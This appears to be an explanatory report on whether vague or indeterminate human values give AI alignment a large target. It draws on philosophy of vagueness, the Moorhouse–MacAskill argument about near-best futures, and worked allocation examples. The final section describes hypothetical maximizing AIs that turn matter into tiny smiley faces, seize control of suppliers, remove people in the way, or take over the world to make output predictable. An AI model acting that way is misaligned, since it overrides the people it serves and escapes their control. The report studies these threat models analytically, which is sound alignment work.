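# Do indeterminate human values leave AI a large target of acceptable outcomes?

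## What is the argument that indeterminate values make alignment easier?

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act in line with what people value. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides it into the technical question of how to build values into a system so that it reliably acts on them, and the normative question of which values those should be. Many people who worry about alignment think human values are exact and intricate, and that a powerful AI would do great harm unless it matched them closely. One reply, which this report calls the optimistic reply, is that human values have no exact content to match, that many different futures would be good enough, and that an AI need only bring about one of them.

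A utility function u gives every outcome a number, so that u(x) > u(y) exactly when x is better than y. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that any ordering of outcomes that obeys certain axioms of rationality can be represented by such a function. One of these axioms is completeness, which requires that, of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. A maximizer is an agent that picks the option scoring highest on its objective, however small the gain over the next best. A proxy is an objective that an AI pursues in place of what people value. In Gabriel's example, researchers wanted an agent to finish the race in the racing game CoastRunners but trained it to maximise its score, which was a proxy. The agent looped in circles collecting points and never finished.

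### Where indeterminacy comes from

Values are indeterminate when no fact settles which of several rankings of outcomes correctly states what people value. Each admissible ranking is a reading, which is one way of making the values exact (philosophers call it a "precisification"). Indeterminate values still rule out some rankings. No reading of ordinary human values puts famine above a good harvest, so the claim that a good harvest is better than famine holds on every reading. Other claims hold only on some readings.

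Vague words are the most familiar source of indeterminate values. A one-day-old is a child and a hundred-year-old is not, but childhood does not end on any particular day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses this case to show that if one more day never turns a child into a non-child, the hundred-year-old is still a child. A legislature can set a cutoff for legal purposes, but this does not change the ordinary meaning of the word. Anyone who values the protection of children therefore has a value without a sharp boundary. Borderline cases are most common in unfamiliar circumstances, because people do not develop criteria for decisions they have never had to make. The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes this point in *Arguments for moral indefinability* with the word "alive", which has no definition sharp enough to settle the status of viruses, fires, AIs and embryos. He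 also doubts that anyone will find precise criteria for contentment or boredom, which matter to how well a life goes.

Values can also lack a common measure. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* takes from Joseph Raz, is a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. According to the small improvement argument, they are not equally good either, because a slightly improved legal career would then have to beat the musical one, and it does not seem to. Different readings could produce this pattern. Law wins on readings that give more weight to money and security, while the clarinet wins on readings that give more weight to music, even if the lawyer's salary rises slightly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a harsher case, a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty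 and moving to a country with material security and no political freedom.

Two careers are strictly incommensurable if it is false that either is better and false that they are equally good. The comparison is indeterminate if those claims are neither true nor false. John Broome and others hold that alleged incommensurability is really vagueness in "at least as good as", while Ruth Chang proposes a fourth relation between the options, which she calls being on a par. The optimistic reply doesn't depend on which account is right, because on any of them the person's values leave a gap that a complete ranking of the two careers could fill in more than one way.

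Inferring values from behaviour raises a different difficulty, because different values can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a woman who has sworn off cigarettes lights one. She may value the cigarette above her health, or she may value her health more but have failed to control herself. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour π and looks for a planner and reward function such that p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner. To prove it, they choose a planner that outputs π whatever the reward.

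Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, as Armstrong and Mindermann found when they measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Reversing both parts of a sensible account (p, R) of someone's behaviour gives a person who wants the opposite of everything in R and systematically acts against those wants. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is identical, and the program is hardly any longer. Some absurd accounts are even simpler than the sensible one. For example, a person could get a reward of 1 for whatever action he takes and 0 for any other, and choose greedily. To do better, an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake and what counts as a want, and these cannot come from observation alone.

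This result concerns what an observer can infer, and a value that no one can infer might still be exact. It makes values indeterminate only if nothing else about the person settles them. Vinding argues in *Is AI Alignment Possible?* that nothing else could, at least for the finer questions, because a brain holds far too little information to rank all the states of the world that an AI might bring about. Someone who knew every detail of a brain would still be guessing about many future dilemmas. One could reply that a person's values are whatever he would endorse after long and well-informed reflection. Ngo answers that there is no canonical "idealised version" of a person, and that different ways of idealising could lead to very different ethical beliefs. However, Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share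 many of the assumptions an observer would need. Shared assumptions would rule out the perverse explanations, but they would probably not settle every trade-off between a cigarette and a longer life. This third route to indeterminacy therefore looks real but much narrower than the theorem alone suggests.

### Ignorance and disagreement are different problems

The encyclopedia entry on vagueness distinguishes indeterminacy from ignorance by whether any method of inquiry could settle the question. A boy who looks borderline obese from across the room is a relative borderline case if a set of scales can settle whether he is obese, because the question has an answer and looking was too crude a method to find it. In an absolute borderline case, no method could settle the question, which suggests that the problem lies in the concept. Values are indeterminate only if they have absolute borderline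 cases. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, use "moral uncertainty" for being unsure which action or theory is right, which is possible even if there is one exact answer that nobody has found.

The test is hard to apply. A snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, but someone who didn't know this might think that "Where does a snake's tail begin?" has no answer. Epistemicists, a minority among philosophers of language, go much further and hold that every vague word has a sharp boundary that no one can discover. Some philosophers similarly hold that the two careers are comparable but that people lack the knowledge to compare them. If views like these are right about value words generally, most of what seems to be indeterminate value is ignorance, and the optimistic reply loses its premise.

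Disagreement between people is also different from indeterminacy. Vinding points out that some people think the ideal future population of sentient beings is zero and others think it should be very large. Each side may have completely exact values that conflict with the other's. Gabriel and Ghazavi call the existence of many reasonable but differing views moral pluralism. Conversely, someone alone on an island could have indeterminate values with no one to disagree with. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says he knows of no one working on alignment who believes in "a single universal set of human 'values'" to put into the machine. He is denying that everybody shares one ranking. The optimistic reply depends on the stronger claim that even one person's values may not amount to a single ranking.

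### The two arguments

The optimistic reply has four steps.

1. No unique ranking of outcomes is the correct statement of what people value.
2. So there is no unique outcome that an AI must bring about.
3. So many outcomes are acceptable.
4. So an AI need only reach a broad region of outcomes, which is much easier than hitting a point.

The region in the last step is the acceptable region, the set of outcomes that are good enough. Once there are several readings, the phrase has more than one meaning. Write u_r for the utility function on reading r, and t_r for the lowest score that counts as good enough on that reading. Then the acceptable region on reading r is

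A_r = { x : u_r(x) ≥ t_r }.

An outcome is acceptable on some reading if it lies in at least one of these sets, and acceptable on every reading if it lies in all of them. Step 3 is ambiguous between the two, and people who make the argument in conversation rarely say which they mean.

The reply is appealing partly because of how ordinary requests work. A girl who tells her parents she wants a toy for her birthday, and no clothes, has ruled out many gifts without naming one, and her parents can satisfy her in many ways. But they have so many options mainly because "toy" is a general word. It covers many clear cases, and would do so even if its boundary were perfectly sharp. The move from step 2 to step 3 depends on how much room indeterminacy adds, which is a separate question.

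The counter-reply is that a strong maximizer picks the outcome that scores highest on its proxy, not a random one. That outcome tends to be an extreme and unfamiliar case of what people asked for, a tendency called edge instantiation. It is least clear what counts as acceptable in such cases, so the size of the acceptable region is little evidence of whether the AI will do well.

The counter-reply is an objection to step 4. Someone who makes it can accept the first three steps, including the claim that the region of acceptable outcomes is enormous, and still deny that a maximizer's task is easy. The two sides then disagree about how an AI selects among outcomes, though they may agree on the philosophy of value in those first steps.

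### Who has held something like the optimistic reply

A written defense of all four steps of the argument is hard to find. The argument comes up in comment threads and conversation, often alongside a separate claim that many societies would arrive at basic rules such as bans on murder and theft, so these rules cannot be a tiny target. That claim is about how natural certain values are, and it could be true even if those values were entirely exact. Several published positions share some of the steps, but most people who hold them do not draw the conclusion.

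Gabriel comes closest to stating the goal in his 2020 paper, where he contrasts two conceptions of value alignment. The minimalist conception means tethering AI to "some plausible schema of human value" and avoiding unsafe outcomes. The maximalist one means aligning AI with the correct or best scheme of values, for a whole society or the whole world. Minimalism fits the optimistic reply well, since "some plausible schema" allows for there being several. But minimalism is a view about what to aim for, and Gabriel does not say that the aim is easy to reach. He also thinks people may eventually have to go beyond it, because a system could be safe and reliable and still be far from what is best. And he accepts the premise of the counter-reply, warning that a proxy can be almost right and still have an optimum that is disastrous by the standard people really care about.

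The essay *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* takes a similar view in more practical terms, arguing that alignment is about "robust reasonable compliance" and has little to do with loving humanity. Many different behaviors could count as reasonable, but the robustness requirement is demanding, since a system that complies sensibly with ordinary requests and fails on strange ones would not meet it.

Ngo gives the fullest defence of the first step. He argues for moral indefinability, the claim that no ethical theory both gives acceptable solutions to all moral dilemmas and has the virtues people want in a theory, such as simplicity, precision and freedom from arbitrariness. His main reason is that moral intuitions evolved to help people coordinate in small ancestral groups, under sometimes conflicting selection pressures, so there is no reason to expect them to give consistent answers to problems on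 a completely different scale. For example, in daily life killing a child is terrible and not having one is fine, but extinction seems terrible whether it results from deaths or from people not having children. Ngo suspects that the best available theories will have to leave some questions open, or endorse an imprecise claim while rejecting every way of making it precise. The latter would be a problem for anyone who works with readings, because no reading would be admissible. He describes himself as only moderately confident in the specific claims.

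Ngo's practical advice sounds like the optimistic reply. He says utilitarianism points in the right direction, towards "lots of good things", and people can move that way without going as far as possible. But he never infers that AI will be easy to align, and the same post contains a version of the counter-reply. Given any precise definition of welfare, he writes, a true utilitarian would "search for edge cases where they could push it to extreme values". He finds reasoning about such a person remarkably similar to reasoning about an unsafe AI. His advice is for people who do not maximise and gives no assurance about maximising agents.

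Vinding starts from much the same premises but sounds gloomier. If nobody's preferences settle what should happen in most future dilemmas, then aligning a machine precisely with them is impossible in principle, and coarse-grained rules are the most anyone can achieve. Vinding does not treat this as good news, though an optimist could, because coarse rules require less. He still thinks the safety of future machines is worth devoting resources to. The difference is partly one of emphasis, but it shows that indeterminacy alone does not determine how difficult alignment is. Indeterminacy lowers the standard of success, but whether an AI meets that standard still depends on what the AI does.

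### The allocation example

In a simple example, an AI has 100 units of resources to divide among three goods. An outcome is a triple of non-negative amounts x₁, x₂ and x₃, with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 100. People want enough of each good, but "enough" is vague. Any minimum m from 5 to 15 units is an admissible way to make it exact, and there is no fact about which minimum is right. Each value of m is therefore a reading, and a division is acceptable on that reading when every good gets at least m units. Real readings would differ about much more than a minimum and could not simply be ranked from lenient to strict, but this simplification keeps the arithmetic short enough to check by hand. The example doesn't specify the AI's objective, so it can be applied to different kinds of agent.

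## Does indeterminacy enlarge the set of acceptable outcomes?

Indeterminacy enlarges the set of outcomes that are acceptable on some reading, and it shrinks the set of outcomes that are acceptable on every reading. Suppose people's values become vaguer, so that one more reading counts as admissible. The outcomes that are acceptable on some reading form the union of the sets A_r, and adding a set to a union never makes it smaller. The outcomes that are acceptable on every reading form the intersection, and adding a set to an intersection never makes it larger. For any particular reading s,

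⋂ A_r ⊆ A_s ⊆ ⋃ A_r.

Indeterminacy therefore supports step 3 of the optimistic reply, that many outcomes are acceptable, only if "acceptable" means acceptable on at least one reading of human values. Many outcomes may also be acceptable on every reading, but that would be despite the indeterminacy, because what people want is general, as with the girl who asks for a toy.

### How large the regions are in the allocation example

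To find how many divisions in the allocation example satisfy a reading, first hand each of the three goods its minimum of m units. This uses up 3m of the 100 units and leaves 100 − 3m to divide in any way at all. The possible divisions of 100 units form a triangle, and those that meet the minimum form a smaller triangle of the same shape, with sides 1 − 3m/100 times as long. Area varies with the square of length, so the acceptable share of all divisions is

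(1 − 3m/100)².

The share of acceptable divisions is 72.25% if the minimum is 5 units, 49% if it is 10 and 30.25% if it is 15. A division that meets the 15-unit minimum also meets the lower ones, so 30.25% of divisions are acceptable on every reading and 72.25% are acceptable on at least one. If the minimum were exactly 10, both figures would be 49%. If the minimum were vaguer, anywhere from 0 to 20 units, every division would be acceptable on at least one reading, but only 16% would be acceptable on every reading.

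If an AI picks uniformly at random from the divisions that are acceptable on at least one reading, its pick has a 30.25/72.25, or 41.9%, probability of being acceptable on every reading.

The odds are better if the minimum is unknown rather than indeterminate. Epistemicists give a small probability to each place where a hidden boundary might lie, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness. If the true minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 15, the same random pick meets it 68.9% of the time, because the pick has to satisfy only one minimum. If the minimum is indeterminate, 68.9% is only the average proportion of readings on which a pick is acceptable.

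Adding goods makes a randomly chosen split of the budget much less likely to be acceptable. If each of n goods must get at least m percent of the budget, the acceptable share of splits is (1 − nm/100)ⁿ⁻¹. As n grows, the stricter minimums soon take up most of the budget.

| Number of goods | Acceptable on some reading | Acceptable on every reading | Chance that a random pick from the former is also in the latter |
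|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.25% | 30.25% | 41.9% |
| 4 | 51.2% | 6.4% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 31.6% | 0.39% | 1.2% |
| 6 | 16.8% | 0.001% | 0.006% |

With seven goods, a minimum of 15 would need 105 units, so no division is acceptable on every reading.

The chance collapses in this table because the minimums and the budget stay fixed while the number of goods grows. People value far more than six things, but extrapolating from the table to all of them could be too pessimistic. With six goods, the chance rises from 0.006% to 11.3% if the minimums shrink in proportion, to between 2.5 and 7.5 units each. If the minimums stay at 5 to 15 but the budget grows to 1,000 units, the chance is 72.7%. An AI powerful enough to decide the future would probably also make people much richer, and for goods that people can have enough of, wealth brings the two sets closer together.

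Wealth helps less if the readings disagree about which good matters. Suppose each of three readings requires at least 40 of the 100 units for a different good and sets no minimum for the others. Then 36% of divisions are acceptable on each reading, and 96% are acceptable on at least one, but none is acceptable on all three, because that would take 120 units. A larger budget would solve this conflict, but it would not help if each reading required 40% of the total.

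### Truth on every reading and truth on some reading

Philosophers of language face the same choice between "some" and "every" when they ask what makes a vague sentence true. Kit Fine (1975) defended a theory called supervaluationism in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*. It holds that a vague sentence is true if and only if it is true on all admissible ways of making it completely precise. The sentence is false if it is false on all of them, and neither true nor false if it is true on some and false on others.

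Fine wanted to explain how logical relations can hold between borderline claims. He imagines a blob on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is false, while "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite. A theory that gives borderline sentences a third truth value, and computes a compound's value from those of its parts, must give both sentences the same value, since all their parts are indefinite. Fine's theory gives them different values because some ways of sharpening the words make the blob both pink and small, but none makes it both pink and red. The allocation example has the same structure. If two goods get 8 units each, it is indeterminate whether each has enough, but "one has enough and the other does not" is false on every reading.

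Supervaluationism keeps the theorems of ordinary logic, including the law that every statement or its negation holds. The drawback, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, is that an "either-or" statement can be true when neither half is true, and "there is a cut-off" can be true when no particular point is the cut-off. For example, on the readings that each require 40 units for a different good, the division (50, 50, 0) is acceptable on two readings and (0, 0, 100) is acceptable on the third, so on every reading at least one of the two is acceptable. But neither is acceptable on every reading, and an AI can bring about only one of them.

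Subvaluationism counts a sentence as true if it is true on at least one reading, whereas supervaluationism requires it to be true on every reading. The theories are duals, because a sentence is true on some reading exactly when its negation is not true on every reading. Cobreros (2013), in *Vagueness: Subvaluationism*, motivates both with a man called Tim who is neither clearly thin nor clearly not thin. Competent speakers are as reluctant to say that Tim is thin as to say that he isn't, but classical logic makes one of the sentences true and the other false. Someone who wants to treat the sentences alike can say that neither is true, as in supervaluationism, or that both are, as in subvaluationism. Dominic Hyde applied subvaluationism to vagueness in 1997, using a logic that Stanisław Jaśkowski had devised about half a century earlier.

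A subvaluationist can accept "8 units is enough" and "8 units is not enough" without accepting the contradiction "8 units is and is not enough", because no single reading makes both true. Chaining such statements together is also unsafe. "If 15 units is enough, so is 14" is true on most readings, and so is each similar step down to zero, yet 15 units is enough on every reading and zero is enough on none. An AI that tested each small cut against whichever reading was most convenient could therefore approve a series of cuts that left a good with nothing, even though no reading makes that division acceptable. The mistake comes from changing the reading between steps, so an optimist who relies on "some reading" has to judge the whole outcome by a single reading.

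The philosopher Rosanna Keefe objects that subvaluationism gives different diagnoses of what seems to be one paradox. If the argument about small steps uses a single general premise, subvaluationists say that the premise is false, but if it uses a long list of particular premises, they say that the premises are all true and the reasoning is invalid. Cobreros replies that this at least explains why each premise looks so plausible. Timothy Williamson objects to supervaluationism because "true on every admissible reading" is itself vague, since nobody can say exactly which readings are admissible. The allocation example hides this problem by stipulating that 15 is admissible and 16 is not. If minimums up to 17 were arguably admissible, the share acceptable on every reading would arguably be 24% instead of 30.25%.

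Choosing a logic does not settle which standard an AI should meet. Fine remarks that the dispute between the two theories may be "purely verbal", since what one calls true, the other calls true and not false. Both theories draw the line between clear and borderline cases in the same place. Fine prefers truth on every reading because it fits the ordinary notions of assertion and verification. By that standard, nobody should assert that an AI's plan is acceptable if it is acceptable only on some readings, but whether to go ahead with the plan is a practical question.

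Everyday choices seem to favour the permissive standard, but they are a poor guide to outcomes whose acceptability is itself indeterminate. Someone choosing between law and the clarinet makes no mistake either way, although neither career is better on every reading. Both are good lives on every reading, however, and only their ranking is indeterminate. A division that gives one good 6 units is a different case, because 6 units is too little on nine tenths of the range of readings. For a decision that affects everyone and can't be undone, it is more natural to require an outcome that is acceptable on every reading. That may be impossible, in which case the agent needs another rule for choosing.

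### Good enough and near the best

The size of the acceptable region also depends on the threshold t_r. A future can be good enough by most people's standards and still fall far short of the best one available. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025) asks what fraction of likely futures would come near the best if humanity survives but makes no serious, coordinated effort to promote the best outcomes.

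They compare futures with a best feasible future, which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A eutopia, or near-best future, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. On their scale, extinction has value 0 and a best feasible future has value 1. Any other future has value p if it is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of a best feasible future and otherwise extinction. A mostly-great future is therefore at least as good as a coin flip between a best feasible future and extinction.

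On this scale many pleasant futures seem to score well. The essay describes a common-sense utopia in which a hundred billion people live at any time, all of them happy and free, with no war or environmental destruction and very little animal suffering. Most people would surely prefer this for certain to a 60% chance of something even better and a 40% chance of extinction. If they are right, its value is above 0.6, which comfortably makes it a mostly great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this judgement is intuitive but conclude that it is probably mistaken.

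Their main reason is that a future everyone enjoys could contain a serious moral flaw that few people notice. Some moral views hold that more happy lives make the world better, and on these the future might have too few people. On others it might have too many people with too little wellbeing. It might treat conscious digital beings as property, or it might give them the vote and so hand them control of a society that mattered because of its distinctively human values. It might fill the galaxy with blissful minds that have no friendships or knowledge, which would be wonderful if only experience counts but close to worthless otherwise. Many of these questions have no answer that is safe on all reasonable moral views. This resembles the readings that each require 40% for a different good, although the essay treats the moral views as rival candidates for the truth, not as readings of one indeterminate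 set of values.

#### Value as a product

A single flaw could remove most of the future's value if that value were a product of several factors. In the essay's illustration, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but the 0.03 reduces their product to 0.021. Now suppose that each of N factors is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected average of the factors is 0.5 for any N, but their expected product is 2⁻ᴺ. With five factors, the expected product is about 0.03, a future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48.

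If 0.48 stands in for the best feasible future, only about 1.6% of futures in this model are mostly great. This result depends heavily on multiplying the five factors. If the value of the future were their average instead, about 69% of futures would reach half the value of the one at the 99.9th percentile. The result also depends on the factors being independent. If they were still multiplied but all rose and fell together, about 13% of futures would be mostly great. The model assumes that value is a product, so the evidence for that has to come from cases.

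Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a person whose life is going well in every respect except for severe depression or chronic pain. Such a life may be closer in value to an ordinary one than to the best lives. That seems right, and it counts against a simple average of the factors. But we would also expect it if each factor had a minimum, as in the allocation example. Minimums can leave a large region of good-enough outcomes, provided there are enough resources, whereas multiplying the factors penalises every shortfall from perfection. People's reactions to depression and pain don't clearly favour either model.

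#### Fussy and easygoing views

The essay's more systematic argument sorts moral views by how demanding they are. A view is fussy if only a narrow range of futures counts as close to the best, and easygoing if a wide range does. As a rough test, a view is fussy if the probability of a future that is mostly great by its standards is below 1% when people try no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes.

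On unbounded views, there is no limit to how much value a world could contain. The most plausible of these views are linear, meaning that twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on a linear view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve a 20-billionth of the possible value. Even filling all the galaxies would not be enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of matter and energy to be far better than almost all others, much as the most intense experiences seem far better than ordinary good ones. If so, linear views are fussy, because a mostly-great future would have to devote most of its resources to something very specific.

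Linear views also rank a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia in one solar system. Many people would reject that ranking, which is one motive for bounded views, on which value can never exceed some limit. A bounded view can make a near-best future easier to reach, since a civilisation could get near the limit without using everything perfectly. But if the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, the view is linear in practice, because human beings can change the total only slightly and a curve is almost straight over small changes.

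This leaves views that set a limit on the difference humanity makes, and set it low enough to reach. Here the result depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Let g be the amount of good in the future, b the amount of bad, and f a function that levels off as the amount of good grows. A view can value the two separately and add the results, or it can subtract the bad from the good first:

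separately: f(g) + f(−b)

jointly: f(g − b)

Suppose a separate view treats good and bad symmetrically, and a common-sense utopia around one star gets more than halfway to the upper limit. If a civilisation spread across all 10²² stars within reach and one part in 10²² of it were bad, the bad parts would add up to a whole star system and get more than halfway to the lower limit. The total would then be less than half the achievable value, however good everything else was. On separate views, a future must therefore be free of almost every trace of evil to achieve most of the possible value. One could also take this as a reason to reject these views, since it seems strange that a single bad star system could cancel half the value of 10²² others.

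Joint views are easygoing because a large amount of good can make up for some bad, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think these views have problems. On a joint view, a future whose good and bad cancel out across millions of galaxies is worth nothing, yet adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great. Views that limit the value of the difference humanity makes can also prefer one option to another that is at least as likely to produce a universe of any given value or better. And if bad futures can be much worse than good ones are good, a joint view may favour extinction to avoid the risk of a bad future. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a narrow range of views is easygoing, and that these views are implausible.

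### Does this refute the optimistic reply?

The argument is strongest against an optimist who hopes for a near-best future. If every admissible reading of people's values is fussy, only a small set of futures is near the best on each reading. The union of these sets could also be small, and their intersection may be empty. Suppose three readings are linear in resources, and the best use of resources on each has almost no value on the others. An even split then achieves about a third of the maximum value on each reading, and no split achieves more than that on all three. So no future is mostly great on every reading, although for each reading there are some futures that are mostly great. Bounded readings would be much easier to satisfy together, because each might require only a small share of the resources.

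But the essay reaches its conclusion by considering only moral views that can compare any two prospects and that satisfy the other standard axioms of expected utility, whereas the optimistic reply denies that human values meet all these conditions. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the first condition, completeness, "a very substantive assumption" and leave highly incomplete views to further work. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) suggests that readers who don't believe in objective moral facts can replace "the correct view" with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. If Ngo is right that there is no canonical way to idealise a person, this replacement could produce several views instead of one.

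An optimist can go further and keep the intuition that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as anything could be, without accepting any of the theories that would justify it. Each theory in the essay conflicts with some strong intuition, as Ngo's moral indefinability would predict. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the flaws of easygoing theories as evidence against easygoingness, but linear theories also have serious flaws, such as favoring a 0.001% gamble over a wonderful future. Still, the optimist needs to explain which readings are admissible. If every complete reading is either fussy or absurd, then the best futures are a narrow target on every reading that isn't absurd.

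Combining moral views is also hard because the result depends on how the views are put on one scale. In one of the essay's examples, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. Giving the three equal weight yields an average of 0.533, just above the mostly-great threshold, but only given the arbitrary choice to put extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on all three views. Other scaling methods can reverse the recommendation. The essay compares a cautious option, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, to an ambitious one, with a 70% chance of eutopia and a 10% chance of dystopia. One method makes the ambitious option far worse than extinction, while another makes it much better than the cautious one. The sets A_r avoid this difficulty because each reading has its own threshold on its own scale. Checking whether a future is acceptable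 on every reading therefore doesn't require comparing units of value across readings.

In a further objection, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a different bounded view, on which the value of a world is the average welfare of its members multiplied by a function of their number that levels off. Adding one happy star system to countless others barely changes either quantity, so the view avoids the problem of tiny changes having decisive effects. One of the essay's authors agreed and noted that Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed a view of this kind. But the view must still apply only to the difference humanity makes, or it becomes linear in practice, and it would probably make near-term extinction look good. The reader accepted that these were important weaknesses. Easygoing views can therefore avoid at least one of the objections to them, but this way of doing so brings other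 problems.

Another reader argued that if value is a product of many factors, someone who fixes one will still have got many others wrong, so the result remains a tiny fraction of the best. This reader thought the futures that deserve most attention are those in which society would get things right fairly reliably unless a catastrophe intervened. The reply was that this would be a serious problem with a hundred factors but might not be with five. The exchange is about which work to prioritise and does not change the size of the target.

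For AI alignment, the most important objection is that near-best may be the wrong standard. When Tremlett (2026) invited forum readers to question Moorhouse in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, one compared society to a ship that should keep moving into better waters, whether or not it reaches the ideal island. Moorhouse hoped that aiming for truly great futures and improving on the default would lead to similar actions in practice. He also warned against treating a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value as barren, since it might be far better than the present and its joy and freedom would be real. The Better Futures series treats the loss of nearly all value, including through takeover by a misaligned AI, separately from the quality of the futures in which humanity avoids such a catastrophe. Most people who worry about alignment are trying to prevent the catastrophe.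 Common-sense utopia would satisfy them, and so would many futures well short of it. *No Easy Eutopia* gives little reason to think that these good-enough futures are rare.

### Hitting a narrow target

Even a tiny set of outcomes may be easy to reach if someone aims for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to the essay, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Very few genomes produce working wings, but wings have evolved more than once through natural selection. For the same reason, the future could be mostly great even if very few possible futures are. MacAskill used to put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of what it could be. After working through these considerations, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

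The estimate stays low because Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt, in the sequel, that most people will aim at the same thing. People with very different outlooks now agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks wellbeing consists of pleasant experience and someone who thinks it consists of satisfied preferences will both want a cure for malaria. Once technology lets each of them build exactly the life they think best, they may want very different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection so far to two people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot. They are bound to be close together now, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people who start with different moral views might still disagree widely.

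The same argument applies to one person with indeterminate values. Readings of their values that agree about malaria may disagree about what to do with a galaxy, so agreement about familiar options is weak evidence of agreement about the options a powerful AI would have. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely route to a mostly-great future is for some people to aim at what is best and trade with everyone else. This works well if the parties want different resources and badly if they make threats. A compromise among readings could work similarly, at least if some uses of resources are good on several of them.

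Engineers succeeded with aeroplanes because they could test whether a machine flew. Someone aiming an AI at the acceptable region needs a comparable test of whether an outcome is acceptable, and there may not be one where readings of human values conflict. The AI's behavior then depends on its own objective, which may not refer to the region. The percentages in the allocation example are the chances of success for an agent that picks at random, but an agent that pursues an objective does not pick at random.

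## Why would a maximizer not choose at random among acceptable outcomes?

A maximizer takes whichever option scores highest, so it has no reason to pick a typical one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's wiki page *Edge instantiation*, which he last edited in 2016, illustrates this with a proposal by Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had suggested using pictures of smiling people to teach AIs the goal of making people smile, hoping they would then make people happy. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough AI would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces.

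If the AI has an amount of matter M and each face uses an amount v, it can make M/v faces. That number is largest when v is smallest, so the AI makes the smallest thing that still counts as a smiling face. Hibbard didn't specify a size in the goal and had no reason to, because human faces are all roughly the same size.

Yudkowsky distinguishes a maximizer's tendency to choose extremes from the problem of ambiguity. Many things count as smiles, and an AI that picked one at random might surprise people, but only by chance. A maximizer picks the highest-scoring option, which is systematically extreme. The optimistic reply that most of the things an AI might pick would be fine addresses the ambiguity. Yudkowsky writes that if an AI avoided extremes, ambiguity would still be a "(severe) problem", but nothing would be exploiting it.

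His argument has two premises. The first is that a highly capable AI can pursue a goal no human would endorse, so it doesn't automatically do what people meant. The second is that human values are complex. If they were simple enough to write down in full, the highest-scoring outcome would be the one people wanted. An optimist can accept both premises, because values can be both vague and complex. Someone may want friendship, health and freedom without knowing exactly how much of each is enough.

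### What an objective leaves out

Russell (2014) writes in *Of myths and moonshine* that if an objective depends on only some of a problem's variables, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". In the smile example, the objective includes the number of faces but not their size. The result may be very bad if people care about one of the variables left out.

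The word "often" matters because an optimizer has no reason to change a variable that makes no difference to its objective. If red and blue faces take the same resources to make, it could choose either colour. It pushes a variable to an extreme when this frees matter, time or money for something the objective rewards, and most of what people value uses at least one of these.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Mindermann on inferring values from behaviour, adds a qualification in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*. He imagines an AI that can make 10 widgets by conventional methods, 15 by efficient ones, 30 by inventing new ones, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry or 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world. A maximizer would take over the world, but an AI whose goal is to make exactly 15 widgets could apparently work efficiently and leave everything else alone.

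But production varies, and this gives even the second AI a reason to seek control. Let w be the number of widgets, and suppose the AI's utility is −(w − 15)². Its expected utility is then

−Var(w) − (E[w] − 15)².

Efficient production makes the second term zero. The AI can still improve the first by making production more predictable, perhaps by building spare capacity, controlling its suppliers and removing people who might get in the way. The gain could be very small. If the standard deviation is one widget, perfect control raises expected utility by only 1, but a maximizer would still pursue that gain unless control lowered its utility in some other way. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell proposes making machines uncertain about the objective, so that they generally avoid changing things whose value they don't know.

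### Where different objectives lead in the allocation example

Suppose the AI in the allocation example maximizes a weighted sum of the three goods, with a weight of 0.34 on good 1 and 0.33 on each of the others. Moving a unit from good 2 or good 3 to good 1 raises the score by 0.01, however few units remain there. The AI therefore keeps moving units until good 1 has all 100. This scores 34, while an even split scores 33.3. The AI has gained 2% by choosing a division that is unacceptable on every reading, because even the most lenient requires 5 units of each good.

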